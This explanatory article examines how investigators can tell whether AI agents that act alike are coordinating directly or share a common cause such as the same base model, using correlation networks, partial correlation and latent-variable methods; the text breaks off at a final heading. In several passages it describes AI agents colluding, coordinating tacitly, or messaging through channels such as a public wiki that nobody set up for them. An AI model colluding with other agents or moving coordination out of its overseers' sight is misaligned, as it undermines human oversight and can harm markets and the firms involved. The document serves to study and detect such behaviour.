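# What correlated actions reveal about AI agents: direct coordination, or a common cause such as shared training

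## The question: what can make two agents act alike

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that carry out tasks such as browsing, writing code, sending messages and placing orders. When several agents do the same thing at about the same time, it can be hard to tell whether they are working together or are alike. For example, two trading agents run by different firms might sell the same asset in the same minute. One may have reacted to the other's sale. Both may have read the same headline, and if both firms use the same model, the agents probably interpreted it the same way. Both may have a stop-loss, an automatic order to sell once the price falls to a set level, at the same round number. Or the timing may be a coincidence.

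The case is invented but plausible. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys trading agents built on language models, some of which already trade real money. It concludes that no single firm's records can show whether agents herd or collude, and it found no study that records coordination across firms in a live market. *Agentic Trading* (2026) lists simultaneous stop-loss sales as a plausible risk when many agents run on similar models. So a firm that owns one of the two agents sees only that agent's part in the event, and anyone who sees what both agents did still has to explain why their actions matched.

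### Correlation, and the networks people draw from it

A unit, in what follows, is anything whose behaviour an observer records and compares: a gene, a neuron, a user account, an AI agent. The usual measure of how closely two units move together is the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of their two records divided by the product of their standard deviations. For units x and y, observed at times t:

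$$r_{xy}=\frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over the whole record. For the trading agents, x and y could be the net amount each one sells in each minute. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the two agents tend to be above their own averages in the same minutes, and near zero when the two records have no linear relationship. Swapping x and y leaves the formula unchanged, so a correlation cannot show which agent followed the other.

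With many units, an analyst can compute this number for every pair and draw a link wherever it passes a chosen threshold, which produces a correlation network. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reviews the use of these networks in nine areas of research, from psychology to climate science. They are popular because data on direct connections are often scarce and correlations are relatively easy to obtain as a substitute. Biologists measure how active thousands of genes are in many individuals and link the genes whose activity rises and falls together, because such genes tend to take part in the same biological functions, and a cluster of them may point to a disease mechanism. Neuroscientists do the same with signals from brain regions. They call the result "functional connectivity", a term that avoids the claim that the links are causal, as *Network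 inference via process motifs for lagged correlation in linear stochastic processes* (Schwarze, Ichinaga and Brunton, 2022) explains. The review by Masuda and colleagues also mentions networks of investors, linked by how similarly they traded Nokia shares from day to day, which is close to the opening case with people in place of agents.

Investigators of online accounts can see what accounts post but seldom the private arrangements behind the posts, so they look for accounts that act on the same thing at the same time. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) started with this approach on a public wiki where AI agents had been writing. Murtuza grouped the edits to each page into time windows, built a coordination network from edits that fell close together, and compared it with the networks expected if author names were randomly reassigned.

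### Where a correlation can come from

A link in such a network suggests that one unit acts on the other. This may be direct coupling, a causal effect that does not pass through any other recorded unit and can run in either direction or both. The effect may also travel along a chain. For example, the first agent's sale may lead a market maker (a dealer who continuously quotes prices to buy and sell) to lower its quote, which then prompts the second agent to act. Whether this counts as a chain or as direct coupling depends on whether the market maker was recorded. If it wasn't, the first agent will appear to affect the second directly.

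A common cause affects two units and so makes them correlated, even if neither affects the other. Masuda and colleagues list several common causes of correlation between genes, such as a protein that regulates two neighbouring genes at once, the temperature at which the sampled individuals live, their ages, and laboratory artefacts whose origin often stays unknown. For the two agents, the obvious candidate is the headline.

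The way cases are selected for investigation can also create a misleading pattern. Suppose two agents each sell in one minute out of ten, independently of each other. Over a thousand minutes, they will both sell in the same minute about ten times. If a surveillance system raises an alert only for joint sales, the investigator will see only those cases, and the agents will seem to always act together. If a log instead keeps only the minutes in which at least one agent sold, the agents will seem to take turns, because whenever one did not sell, the other must have. In causal modelling, the alert is a collider, which is an effect with two causes. Causes that were independent in the full record can become dependent when the analyst looks only at cases where the collider took a particular value.

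Agents can also appear to act alike by chance, and comparing more pairs produces more chance matches. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. If none of them were related, a test that wrongly flags one unrelated pair in twenty would add about 250 false links to the network. Trends over time can also produce false links, even in long records. A standard example, from the philosopher Elliott Sober, is that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in London have both risen over the past few centuries. The two are correlated, but nobody supposes that they influence each other or share a cause. Two agents could be correlated in the same way if their owners both raised their trading limits over the same month.

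### Reichenbach's principle and screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause was published in 1956, after his death. According to this principle, if two events happen together more often than they would if they were independent, and neither causes the other, then some earlier event causes both. The correlation disappears once we know whether the earlier event happened. In the cases where it happened, and also in those where it did not, learning about one of the two events no longer changes the probability of the other. Reichenbach called this screening off.

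The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) discusses Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre company. Its two leads usually eat at the same restaurant, which serves tainted food one night in ten. Each lead falls ill with probability 0.8 after eating tainted food and 0.1 otherwise.

| Nights considered | Leading lady ill | Leading man ill | Product of the two | Both ill |
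|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainted food | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| No tainted food | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All nights | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.0289 | 0.073 |

Over all nights, both leads are ill about two and a half times as often as they would be if their illnesses were independent, and the Pearson correlation between the two illnesses is 0.31. In each of the upper rows, the probability that both are ill exactly equals the product of their separate probabilities. On a night when the food was bad, knowing that the leading lady is ill doesn't change the probability that the leading man is ill. A correlation network with a threshold of 0.3 would still link the two actors, even though neither infects the other.

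A single coincidence can establish little. With the same numbers, if both leads are ill tonight, the probability that the food was tainted is about 0.88, so tainted food is the wrong explanation on roughly one such night in eight. The principle supports inferring a kind of cause from a repeated pattern, not from a single event such as one joint sale by two trading agents.

Screening off also can't distinguish a common cause from a chain. If X affects Z only through Y, then X and Z are correlated but become independent once Y is fixed, and the same happens if Y causes both. Suppose the two agents' sales are unrelated once an analyst holds the asset's price fixed. The price may have driven both sales, or one agent's sale may have moved the price, which then led the other agent to sell. Time stamps can help, since a common cause has to come before both sales, whereas in the chain one sale comes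 before the price change.

Agents may also have several common causes at once, so holding one fixed leaves the correlation due to the others. For numerical records, the usual way to hold other variables fixed is partial correlation, the correlation left between two units after removing the linear effect of other measured variables from both. It can only adjust for variables that someone measured. Philosophers still argue over how general Reichenbach's principle is, and the most serious apparent exceptions come from quantum mechanics, but the everyday version is enough for trading agents.

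### Three explanations for agents that act alike

AI agents can have unusually many common causes for their behavior, such as the same base model, overlapping training data, similar prompts, the same news feed and the same tools. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) gives a clear example. It split twelve agents into three groups, gave each group a fixed random rule for turning inputs into one of four outputs, and trained every agent separately to match its group's rule. The agents exchanged no messages, shared no parameters and received no reward that depended on another agent's actions. Agreement within groups still reached 0.984. If all twelve agents received the same inputs, a correlation network of their outputs would show three tight clusters, but none of the links would be an effect of one agent on another.

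Commercial models act somewhat alike, though they don't all follow the same rule. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same trading scenarios separately, and the models' decisions were correlated. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites evidence from actual markets that order flow in hard-to-read firms became more one-sided after the public launch of ChatGPT. Many investors relying on the same few models could explain this change, but so could investors copying one another, so the change alone does little to show which happened.

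Agents that share a model can still make uncorrelated decisions. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) points out that this happens when they all act at random with the same probability, each independently of the others. Their decisions become correlated when they apply similar deterministic reasoning to the same history. Something has to vary from one occasion to the next and reach both agents, and shared training then makes them respond to it in the same way. A list of common causes should therefore include the inputs as well as the model.

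Tacit coordination can look the same from outside, but each agent chooses based on what it expects the others to choose, and no information passes between them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook example, in which two players each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Uniform random picks would match one time in a hundred, but people do far better by choosing numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100, which are called focal points. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from mere resemblance in a way experimenters can use. It defines "primary" monoculture as the similarity agents show when nothing rewards them for matching, and "strategic" monoculture as the adjustment they make when matching or differing is rewarded. If the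 similarity changes with the incentive, a common cause cannot fully explain it.

Direct coordination requires agents to receive information from each other through a channel and adjust their actions to it. A channel is any route by which one agent's output can reach another agent, whether or not anybody built it for that purpose. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes how thousands of AI agents helped one another through a timed test in June 2026 by editing a small public wiki, which its owners had not set up for them. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites an old result from computing, that a shared data store is already a medium of coordination for the programs that read and write it. A market price is also a channel, since one agent's sale moves the price that the other agent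 reads.

Messages between two agents don't prove that they coordinated directly. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* also cites work by Lowe and colleagues showing that a signal can carry information about its sender without affecting its receiver. To establish direct coordination, one has to show that the receiving agent would have acted differently without the message. The definition doesn't require an agreement or an intention to collude, though a court might care about either.

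All three explanations can hold at once, and one can lead to another. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) raises the possibility that near-identical agents are good at guessing where other copies would set up a message board. In that case, shared training would make the agents similar, the similarity would help each one predict where the others would go, and they would then exchange messages there. Such agents would be both alike and coordinating, so the useful question is how much of the similarity in their actions each explanation accounts for.

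### Why the answer matters

Direct coordination and shared training need different remedies. Cutting a communication channel stops agents from coordinating through it, but two agents on the same model will still sell together when they read the same headline. Moving one firm to a different model may make the agents act less alike, but they can still coordinate through any message board they share. Ballestero and colleagues quote US officials who have worried about each problem. Daniel Glad, an antitrust official, expects companies to ask whether their AI tools help them coordinate with competitors. Gary Gensler, as head of the securities regulator in 2023, warned of herding by traders who all take their signal from the same base model. An investigator who mistakes this herding for collusion accuses firms that have not coordinated and does not prevent the next sell-off.

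The reason agents act alike also determines what to expect from them under new conditions. Perrault and Wilder compare an agent that helps its copies because it values the group with one that helps them because their goals happen to coincide. The two behave identically now, but if the copies were given opposed rewards, the first should keep helping and the second should stop.

An investigator therefore begins by listing everything the agents share, such as base model, training data, prompts, inputs and tools. The investigator then compares the agents' similarity with an isolated baseline, which is how similarly the same agents act on the same prompts and inputs when no channel connects them. Finally, the investigator changes one agent, input or channel and observes what else changes.

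## How a common cause puts false links into a correlation network

A single item on that list can be enough to make two agents correlated, and a little algebra shows by how much. Let Z be a source that varies from one observation to the next, such as how bad the news is in each minute. Unit X responds to it with strength a, unit Y responds with strength b, and each unit also has some noise of its own:

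$$X = aZ + e_1, \qquad Y = bZ + e_2$$

For the two trading agents, X and Y could be the amounts they sell in a minute. The noise terms cover whatever affects only one agent, such as a client withdrawing money, and they are independent of each other and of Z. Neither unit appears in the other's equation, so there is no direct coupling.

The only thing X and Y have in common is Z, so their covariance is ab times the variance of Z. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation:

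$$r_{XY}=\frac{ab\,\sigma_Z^2}{\sqrt{(a^2\sigma_Z^2+\sigma_1^2)(b^2\sigma_Z^2+\sigma_2^2)}}$$

If a and b are both 1 and all three variances are 1, the covariance is 1, each unit has a variance of 2, and the correlation is 0.5. If one agent sells on bad news and the other buys, b is −1 and the correlation is −0.5.

When a and b are both 1 and the two noise terms are equally large, the correlation equals the share of each unit's variance that comes from the source. In a turbulent week, when the variance of the news is nine times that of the noise, the correlation is 0.9. In a calm week, when the variance of the news is one ninth that of the noise, it is 0.1. The agents would appear much more closely linked in the turbulent week, although nothing about them had changed.

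The correlation of 0.5 is also the product of the two units' correlations with the source, each about 0.71. *Expansion of net correlations in terms of partial correlations* (Arenaza, Risau-Gusmán and Samengo, 2024) extends this idea to larger networks by writing the correlation between two variables in terms of all the paths that connect them, both the direct link and the paths through other variables. The paper illustrates an indirect path with the positive correlation across countries between the numbers of breeding storks and human births, which probably arises because larger countries have more of both.

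### Ten units and one source

The number of false links grows much faster than the number of units. Suppose ten units all respond to Z in the same way, so that each of their 45 pairs has a true correlation of 0.5. An analyst with 100 independent observations links every pair whose correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires a value of about 0.2. Most of the measured correlations will fall between 0.34 and 0.63, and each pair has only about a 0.03% chance of missing the threshold. The analyst will almost certainly draw all 45 links, even though none of the units affects another. With ten unrelated units, the same test would produce about two links.

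Collecting more data makes this worse. The table shows how many of the 45 false links an analyst should expect to find when the source accounts for half of each unit's variance and when it accounts for a tenth.

| Observations | Correlation needed for significance at 5% | False links, true correlation 0.5 | False links, true correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 29 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 45 | 8 |
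| 1,000 | 0.06 | 45 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 45 | 45 |

With a long enough record, even a slight shared influence links every agent to every other. A fixed correlation threshold, such as 0.3, would remove the links caused by a weak influence but keep all those caused by a strong one.

Stricter significance tests don't help much either. Dividing the 5% error rate among the 45 pairs raises the correlation threshold at 100 observations to about 0.32, and on average more than 44 of the false links still pass. Such corrections guard against correlations that arise by chance, but these correlations are real, and the mistake is to read them as causal. *Unexpected links reflect the noise in networks* (Yambartsev, Perlin and colleagues, 2013) tested error estimates for gene networks by simulating two separate networks and pooling their data, so that any link between the two was an error. The test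 did not count a link as an error if it joined two genes in the same network that respond to the same regulator, so a network could score well and still contain many common-cause links.

### Different mechanisms, identical data

One might hope that a closer look at the data would reveal the common cause. Consider a second model, in which there is no Z and X acts directly on Y:

$$Y = 0.5X + e, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(X)=2, \quad \mathrm{Var}(e)=1.5$$

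The variance of Y is 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2, and its covariance with X is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same values as in the common-cause model. If all the variables are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the variances and the covariance determine the whole joint distribution, so the two models produce the same scatter plot and the same value of every other statistic. A third model, in which Y acts on X, produces them too. The models differ in what would happen if someone forced X up by one unit. Y would rise by 0.5 on average if X acts on it, but would stay the same if Z drives both.

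Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, point out that a single unseen third neuron could produce any joint distribution of two neurons' activity, not just a normal one. Even if neuron A does influence neuron B, the recordings would look the same if a hidden source carried a copy of A's signal to B instead. Mehler and Kording think this is a practical problem as well as a logical one, because even a recording of a few hundred neurons leaves out vastly more than it includes. Their examples of papers that read too much into correlations include one that Kording co-wrote in 2008. Someone investigating AI agents may be better off, since the model, the prompt and the news feed are often known, but it is hard to be sure that the agents have no other common cause.

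The order of events can also mislead. Suppose one agent checks a news feed every minute, the other sees each item a minute later, and the news in one minute is unrelated to the news in the next. Their sales in the same minute will be uncorrelated, but the first agent's sales will have a correlation of 0.5 with the second agent's sales a minute later, so the second agent will seem to follow the first. Granger causality, a common test of whether one record's past helps to predict another, would find that the first agent's past sales help to predict the second's. Mehler and Kording also criticize this method.

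A correlation network doesn't show whether two variables are linked directly or correlated for another reason, such as a common cause. *From correlation to causation networks* (Opgen-Rhein and Strimmer, 2007) therefore uses a correlation network only as a starting point and refines it with partial correlations.

### A common cause can also hide a real link

The opposite error is just as possible. Suppose the first agent sells on bad news as before, so that X = Z + e₁. The second agent also sells on bad news, but it buys half of whatever it sees the first agent sell:

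$$Y = Z - 0.5X + e_2$$

The news adds 1 to the covariance of X and Y. The direct effect adds −0.5 times the variance of X, or −1. These cancel, so the correlation is zero, and a correlation network would show no link between the two agents even though one reacts to every sale the other makes.

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but approximate cancellation is enough to hide the link. If the coupling is between −0.4 and −0.6, the true correlation lies within 0.12 of zero, and an analyst with 100 observations would usually miss the link. With a weaker coupling of −0.2, the correlation is 0.33, so the analyst would draw a positive link between the agents although the direct effect is negative. Mehler and Kording describe a similar reversal for two neurons and two states of attention. One neuron excites the other, but each state makes a different neuron more active and the other less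 active, so their activity is negatively correlated across the two states.

This could easily happen with AI agents that divide up work. Two agents with the same training may tend to pick the same task from a list. If the second agent checks what the first has claimed and picks another task, their choices may overlap no more often than by chance. An observer who looked only for similar behaviour would miss the coordination.

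### When a threshold recovers the real network

In these examples the source was missing from the record, but false links can appear even when an analyst records every unit. Lünsmann, Kirst and Timme (2017) show this in *Transition to reconstructibility in weakly coupled networks*, which tests how well thresholding correlations recovers a known network. Each unit in their model drifts back to a resting value, is pulled towards the units that act on it, and receives its own independent noise. A single number, α, sets the strength of the pull. The researchers calculated the correlations exactly from the equations, which removed sampling error, and then checked whether any threshold would put every directly coupled pair above it and every uncoupled pair below it. This is easier than working with real data, where the analyst doesn't know which threshold is best.

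Thresholding still failed to recover many networks. Lünsmann and colleagues show two statistically similar networks of 15 units, with an average of five links per unit and the same coupling strength. One threshold recovers the first network perfectly, but no threshold recovers the second.

Common causes are one reason for such failures. In the simplest case that fails, two sources each act on the same two units, so there are four real links and one possible false link. Solving the model for this case gives the following correlations.

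| Coupling strength α | Each source and each unit it acts on | The two units that share the sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.488 | 0.571 |

At a strength of 2, the false link is stronger than the real ones, so any threshold low enough to keep the real links also keeps the false one. The false link overtakes the real ones at a strength of about 1.16, or about 0.36 with five shared sources instead of two.

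Relays can also create false links. If one unit acts on several others and these all act on a last one, the first and last units can be strongly correlated without any direct coupling. Differences between distant parts of a network can also cause errors. In an example from Lünsmann and colleagues, a correlation threshold recovers the links in each of two rings of units when the rings are separate, but not when they belong to the same network, because a single threshold then has to suit both.

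Thresholding works when coupling is weak. A direct effect crosses one link, so when the coupling strength α is small, the correlation it produces is proportional to α. A common cause or a relay needs two links, so its correlation is proportional to α². Halving α therefore halves the correlations from direct effects but cuts those from common causes and relays to about a quarter. Lünsmann and colleagues prove that every network in their model can be recovered below some critical coupling strength, which depends on the network.

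The proof offers limited reassurance because it uses exact correlations, and weak coupling makes those for real links very small. At a coupling strength of 0.1, an analyst would need roughly 1,600 independent observations for a 50% chance of finding a given real link significant. The proof also assumes that the record includes every unit and that the units' noise is independent. An unrecorded headline that reaches ten agents breaks these assumptions. Reducing the coupling between the agents would then weaken the real links but not the false ones.

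Recovery also depends on how evenly the incoming links are spread. Lünsmann and colleagues show that some threshold works at any coupling strength in a ring where every unit receives the same number of links from its nearest neighbours. When they randomly rewired rings of 150 units, recovery became worse as the number of incoming links varied more from unit to unit, while variation in outgoing links made almost no difference. A unit with many inputs is only weakly correlated with each of them, so a threshold that suits a unit with two inputs will miss the real links of a unit with twenty. Agents that read very different numbers of sources would probably cause the same problem.

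### Shared sources in genes, brains and sheep

Biologists often take a correlation between two genes as a sign that the cell regulates them together. Most such studies use bulk tissue, in which every sample mixes many types of cell. A sample with more neurons will have higher levels of all the genes that are most active in neurons, whether or not anything regulates them jointly. In the earlier equations, the mix of cells is Z, and a gene's a or b depends on how much its activity differs between cell types.

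In *Untangling the effects of cellular composition on coexpression analysis*, Farahbod and Pavlidis (2020) measured the size of this effect in samples of human brain cortex. They predicted the levels of other genes from marker genes, which are active mainly in one type of cell and so reflect the mix of cell types in a sample. For the median gene, the prediction explained 68% of the variance between samples. Random sets of other genes predicted less well. In data from individual nuclei of a single cell type, where the mix can't vary, the markers explained only about 4% of the variance on average.

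The clusters rich in marker genes held 49% of all the links in the correlation network. When Farahbod and Pavlidis removed the estimated effect of the cell mix, the density of links in three clusters of neuronal genes fell to about a half, a sixth and a fourteenth of its original level. False links of this kind replicate well, because cell types differ in much the same way in every brain and the cell mix varies among the samples in every dataset. The presence of many of the same links in other brain datasets therefore does not confirm that the genes share regulation.

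The cell mix also hid real links. When Farahbod and Pavlidis analysed each type of neuron separately, they identified 7,678 links that recurred across types. Only 63% of these pairs had an above-median correlation in bulk tissue, compared with 50% of all pairs.

Not everyone finds such a large effect. *Cell type heterogeneity in gene co-expression networks* (2025), a review, cites work by Harris, Crow and colleagues in which the core correlations stayed largely the same across cell types. The review suggests that Harris and colleagues may have found this because they kept only genes with high average activity across cell types.

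In brain imaging, a simpler common cause is head movement in the scanner. *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks* (2012) found that movement strengthened many correlations between nearby brain regions and weakened many between distant ones, even after standard corrections. When the researchers reduced this effect in their own data, some of their earlier conclusions about brain development changed. However, *Removing motion and physiological artifacts from intrinsic BOLD fluctuations* cites a study of 1,000 people in which movement did not account for most of the observed correlations.

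In both of these fields, some of the correlation may still come from real interaction. By contrast, the wild sheep populations on Hirta and Boreray, two islands in the St Kilda archipelago off Scotland, can't interact with each other. India Environment Portal's *Counting sheep* reports that migration between the islands is impossible because sheep don't swim. Yet Grenfell and colleagues (1998), in *Noise and determinism in synchronized sheep dynamics*, found that the two populations rose and fell together over 40 years, with a correlation of 0.685. The likely common cause is the weather.

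It is harder to say how similar the weather on the two islands must have been. Grenfell and colleagues first estimated that the weather shocks needed a correlation above 0.9. Blasius and Stone (2000), in *Nonlinearity and the Moran effect*, found a mistake in the model and pointed out that the record contained only 18 pairs of counts. They calculated that in a record this short, a weather correlation of just 0.3 would produce a match at least as close as the observed one about one time in twenty. Grenfell and colleagues accepted the correction and lowered their estimate to around 0.8 for long records.

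## Adjusting for a common cause, and where adjustment fails

An analyst who has a record of the common cause can use partial correlation to subtract its effect and check whether any correlation remains. For X and Y given Z, the analyst predicts X from Z and Y from Z by linear regression, keeps the prediction errors, and correlates them. The three ordinary correlations give the same answer:

$$r_{XY\cdot Z}=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}$$

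In the one-source model with equal variances, X and Y each have a correlation of about 0.71 with Z. The product of those two correlations is 0.5, which equals the correlation between X and Y, so the numerator of the partial correlation is zero and the false link disappears. Adjustment can also uncover a real link. The agent that sold on bad news but bought half of whatever it saw the other agent sell has zero correlation with that agent, but their partial correlation is −0.45 when the news is held fixed.

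When there are many units, the analyst usually wants the correlation between two of them with all the others held fixed. Inverting the covariance matrix gives this for every pair at once. If P is the inverse, then

$$r_{ij\cdot \text{rest}}=-\frac{P_{ij}}{\sqrt{P_{ii}P_{jj}}}$$

For X, Y and Z in the one-source model, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\1&2&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\\-1&-1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

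Every entry of the covariance matrix is positive, but the entry for X and Y in its inverse, P, is zero. A network drawn from P therefore links Z to both X and Y but doesn't link X and Y to each other. Peterson, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*, used the inverse for brain scans because it takes less computing than the regressions and gives nearly identical results.

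### When the record of the source is noisy

Analysts seldom have an exact record of the source. For the two trading agents, Z is how bad the news was, and the analyst might have only a sentiment score computed from the headlines. Call the score W and suppose that half of its variance is noise, so that W = Z + u, where u is independent of everything else and has the same variance as Z. Each agent's correlation with W is then 0.5 instead of 0.71, and the partial correlation is

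$$r_{XY\cdot W}=\frac{0.5-0.5\times 0.5}{1-0.5^2}=0.33$$

So the adjustment removes only a third of the false correlation. A less noisy score removes more, but any noise leaves some of the correlation in place, and a long enough record will make it statistically significant. The last column below gives the number of independent observations at which an analyst using a 5% test has an even chance of inferring the false link.

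| Share of the score's variance that is noise | Partial correlation left | Observations for an even chance of a false link |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 39,000 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 470 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 36 |

A trading agent that acts once a minute, around the clock, produces 39,000 observations in less than a month. With that many observations, even a small link between agents' actions can be highly significant. If an analyst reports such a link "after controlling for the news", it may reflect only error in the score used to measure the news.

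The analyst can correct for noise in the score if they know how noisy it is. Two scores of the same headlines with independent errors would have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, which is the share of each score's variance that comes from Z. Dividing each agent's correlation with the score by the square root of that share brings it back to 0.71, and the partial correlation returns to zero. This requires the errors to be independent. If both scores come from the same language model, they probably share some mistakes, and the correction will be too small.

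### When nobody measured the source

Suppose the analyst has no record of the source at all, only of ten units that respond to it equally, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Holding the other eight units fixed still helps, because each of them is a noisy copy of the source. For n units that all have the same correlation r, the partial correlation of any two given the rest is

$$r_{ij\cdot\text{rest}}=\frac{r}{1+(n-2)r}$$

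For ten units with pairwise correlations of 0.5, each partial correlation is 0.5/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 0.1. All 45 false links remain, but they are weaker. An analyst would find about 7 of them significant with 100 observations, about 40 with 1,000, and all of them with 10,000. Recording a hundred units instead of ten would lower each partial correlation to about 0.01 but raise the number of false links to 4,950.

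If all ten units respond equally to the source, a threshold just above 0.1 removes these links and can still keep a real link, which could easily be stronger. But if two of the ten respond three times as strongly as the others, their partial correlation is 0.5, while any two of the other eight have a partial correlation of 0.04. Two agents that run on a more reactive model than the rest could look like this, and a threshold would then wrongly identify them as directly linked.

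In *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, Waldorp and Marsman (2020) proved in general that if a single unmeasured variable accounts for all the correlations between a set of units, and every unit responds to it, then no partial correlation between them is zero and the network is fully connected. In their example, three units respond to the source with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their ordinary correlations are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.20, and their partial correlations are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.11. They also cite a result by Junker and Ellis that the partial correlations vanish only when there are infinitely many units, because only then do the other units determine the source exactly.

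The proof came out of a dispute in psychology, where researchers draw networks of symptoms or test answers. Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger had objected that a partial correlation discards whatever two variables share with the rest of the network. In a large network, they argued, this would be most of what the two variables share with each other, so the remaining links would be mainly "random and systematic error". Waldorp and Marsman replied that when one general ability drives the answers to an intelligence test, the network is full, whereas the objection implies it would be empty. They added that partial correlations lose no information, because inverting the matrix again recovers the covariances.

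The mathematics seems to settle that dispute in favour of Waldorp and Marsman, who wanted the network to retain the influence of the shared ability. But the same result is a problem for anyone who wants a link to mean direct coupling, such as an investigator of AI agents trying to remove the influence of shared training.

Partial correlations are also unstable in short records. With as many units as observations, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and with somewhat more observations the estimates still vary widely between recordings. Peterson and colleagues found that regularization makes them much more reliable. They recommend the graphical lasso, which penalizes the size of the entries in the inverse matrix and sets many of the small ones to exactly zero. However, Waldorp and Marsman point out that the lasso assumes each unit has few links. When one hidden source has produced all the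 links, the lasso deletes some and keeps others. The result would look like a believable sparse network, although the remaining links may have survived only by chance or because the units they connect respond strongly to the source.

Information from outside the record can help identify false links. *Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Independence Graphs Improves Functional Connectivity Estimates* warns that partial correlation produces false links when some brain regions are missing from the analysis. It combines the activity data with scans of nerve fibres, since two regions can interact directly only if fibres connect them. The equivalent for AI agents is a list of the channels between them. If no channel connects two agents, a link between them cannot be direct coordination. But agents can use channels nobody thought to list, as they did with the public wiki.

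### Modelling the hidden source

Some methods try to infer the hidden source from the pattern it leaves. For the ten equal units, the inverse covariance matrix has 10/11 everywhere on its diagonal and −1/11 everywhere else. It can be written as

$$\Sigma^{-1}=I-\tfrac{1}{11}J$$

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and J is a matrix of ones. The identity matrix contains no links, which is the correct network once the source is held fixed. All the false links are in the other term, and that term has a very simple form: every row is the same, so its rank is one.

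Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky turned this into a general method in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* (2012). They write the inverse covariance matrix as S − L. S is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero, and its nonzero entries are the links between units with the hidden sources held fixed. L has low rank, equal to the number of hidden sources. The method looks for the S and L that best fit the data, with penalties on the entries of S and on L so that it adds a link or a source only when the fit improves enough.

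They tried it on the monthly share returns of 84 large American companies from 1990 to 2007. Without hidden sources, a sparse network needed 646 links. With five hidden sources it needed 135, and the model fitted the data better with fewer parameters. Some of the strongest remaining links joined companies in the same industry, such as AT&T and Verizon, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, and the oil-services firms Baker Hughes and Schlumberger. These links need not be direct effects. The price of oil probably moves both oil-services firms, but it may affect too few of the 84 companies for the method to treat it as a hidden source.

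The method assumes that the data are jointly normal and that there are few hidden sources relative to the number of units. Each hidden source must affect most of the units, because the method may otherwise mistake its effect for direct links. Each unit must also have direct links to only a few others, because the method may mistake a densely connected group for the effect of a hidden source. *Discussion* (2012), a published comment on the paper, explains that these mistakes are possible because a matrix can be both sparse and low-rank, in which case the data can't determine whether it represents direct links or the effect of hidden sources. In simulations with 36 units, Chandrasekaran and colleagues recovered the right network given enough data, but they had connected each hidden source to 80% of the units, in line with the method's assumptions.

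The assumption about dense groups matters most for AI agents. Suppose there is no hidden source, and ten agents take turns in random order. At its turn, each agent sets its action to a tenth of the sum of the other nine agents' latest actions, plus independent noise with a variance of 1.1. Every agent is coordinating directly with every other. In the long run, each agent's actions have a variance of 2 and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, as in the model with one source and no coordination. An analyst who compares snapshots taken far apart in time therefore gets the same covariance matrix and the same split, with one hidden source and no links. Discarding L as the effect of shared training would then discard all of the coordination.

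The method is therefore better at finding a few coordinating agents in a large population than at deciding whether the whole population is coordinating. For example, if three out of a thousand agents with the same training coordinated, they would leave links in S that the shared training could not easily explain.

Removing leading principal components is a simpler, older approach with the same weakness. The leading principal component is the weighted sum of the units' records that accounts for the most total variance. For the ten equal units, it is proportional to their average and accounts for 55% of the variance. The analyst subtracts it from every record and correlates what is left. This assumes that the largest source of variation is the unwanted one.

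Even when this assumption is true, the result can mislead. Subtracting the average removes the source completely, but it also forces the ten remainders to add up to zero, which gives each pair a correlation of −0.11. With 1,000 observations, about 42 of the 45 pairs would have a significant negative correlation, and the agents would appear to avoid one another. When the assumption is false, the analyst can remove the coordination itself. If four of ten otherwise unrelated agents coordinate, with correlations of 0.8 among themselves, the leading component is their coordination, and removing it leaves correlations of −0.33 within the group.

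Accuracy figures for methods that allow for hidden sources also need care, because they often come from simulated data. Sun, Markham and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing pitfalls in implicit unobserved confounding synthesis*, examined the usual procedure for simulating such data. It adds a hidden common cause only to pairs in which neither unit affects the other, directly or indirectly, which excludes agents that share training and also communicate. The procedure also makes the variance of each unit's noise larger than the sum of its covariances with the noise of all other units. For ten units with equal correlations and no direct links, this keeps the correlation below 0.11, so the procedure could not produce the example of ten units with correlations of 0.5.

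### Holding a common effect fixed

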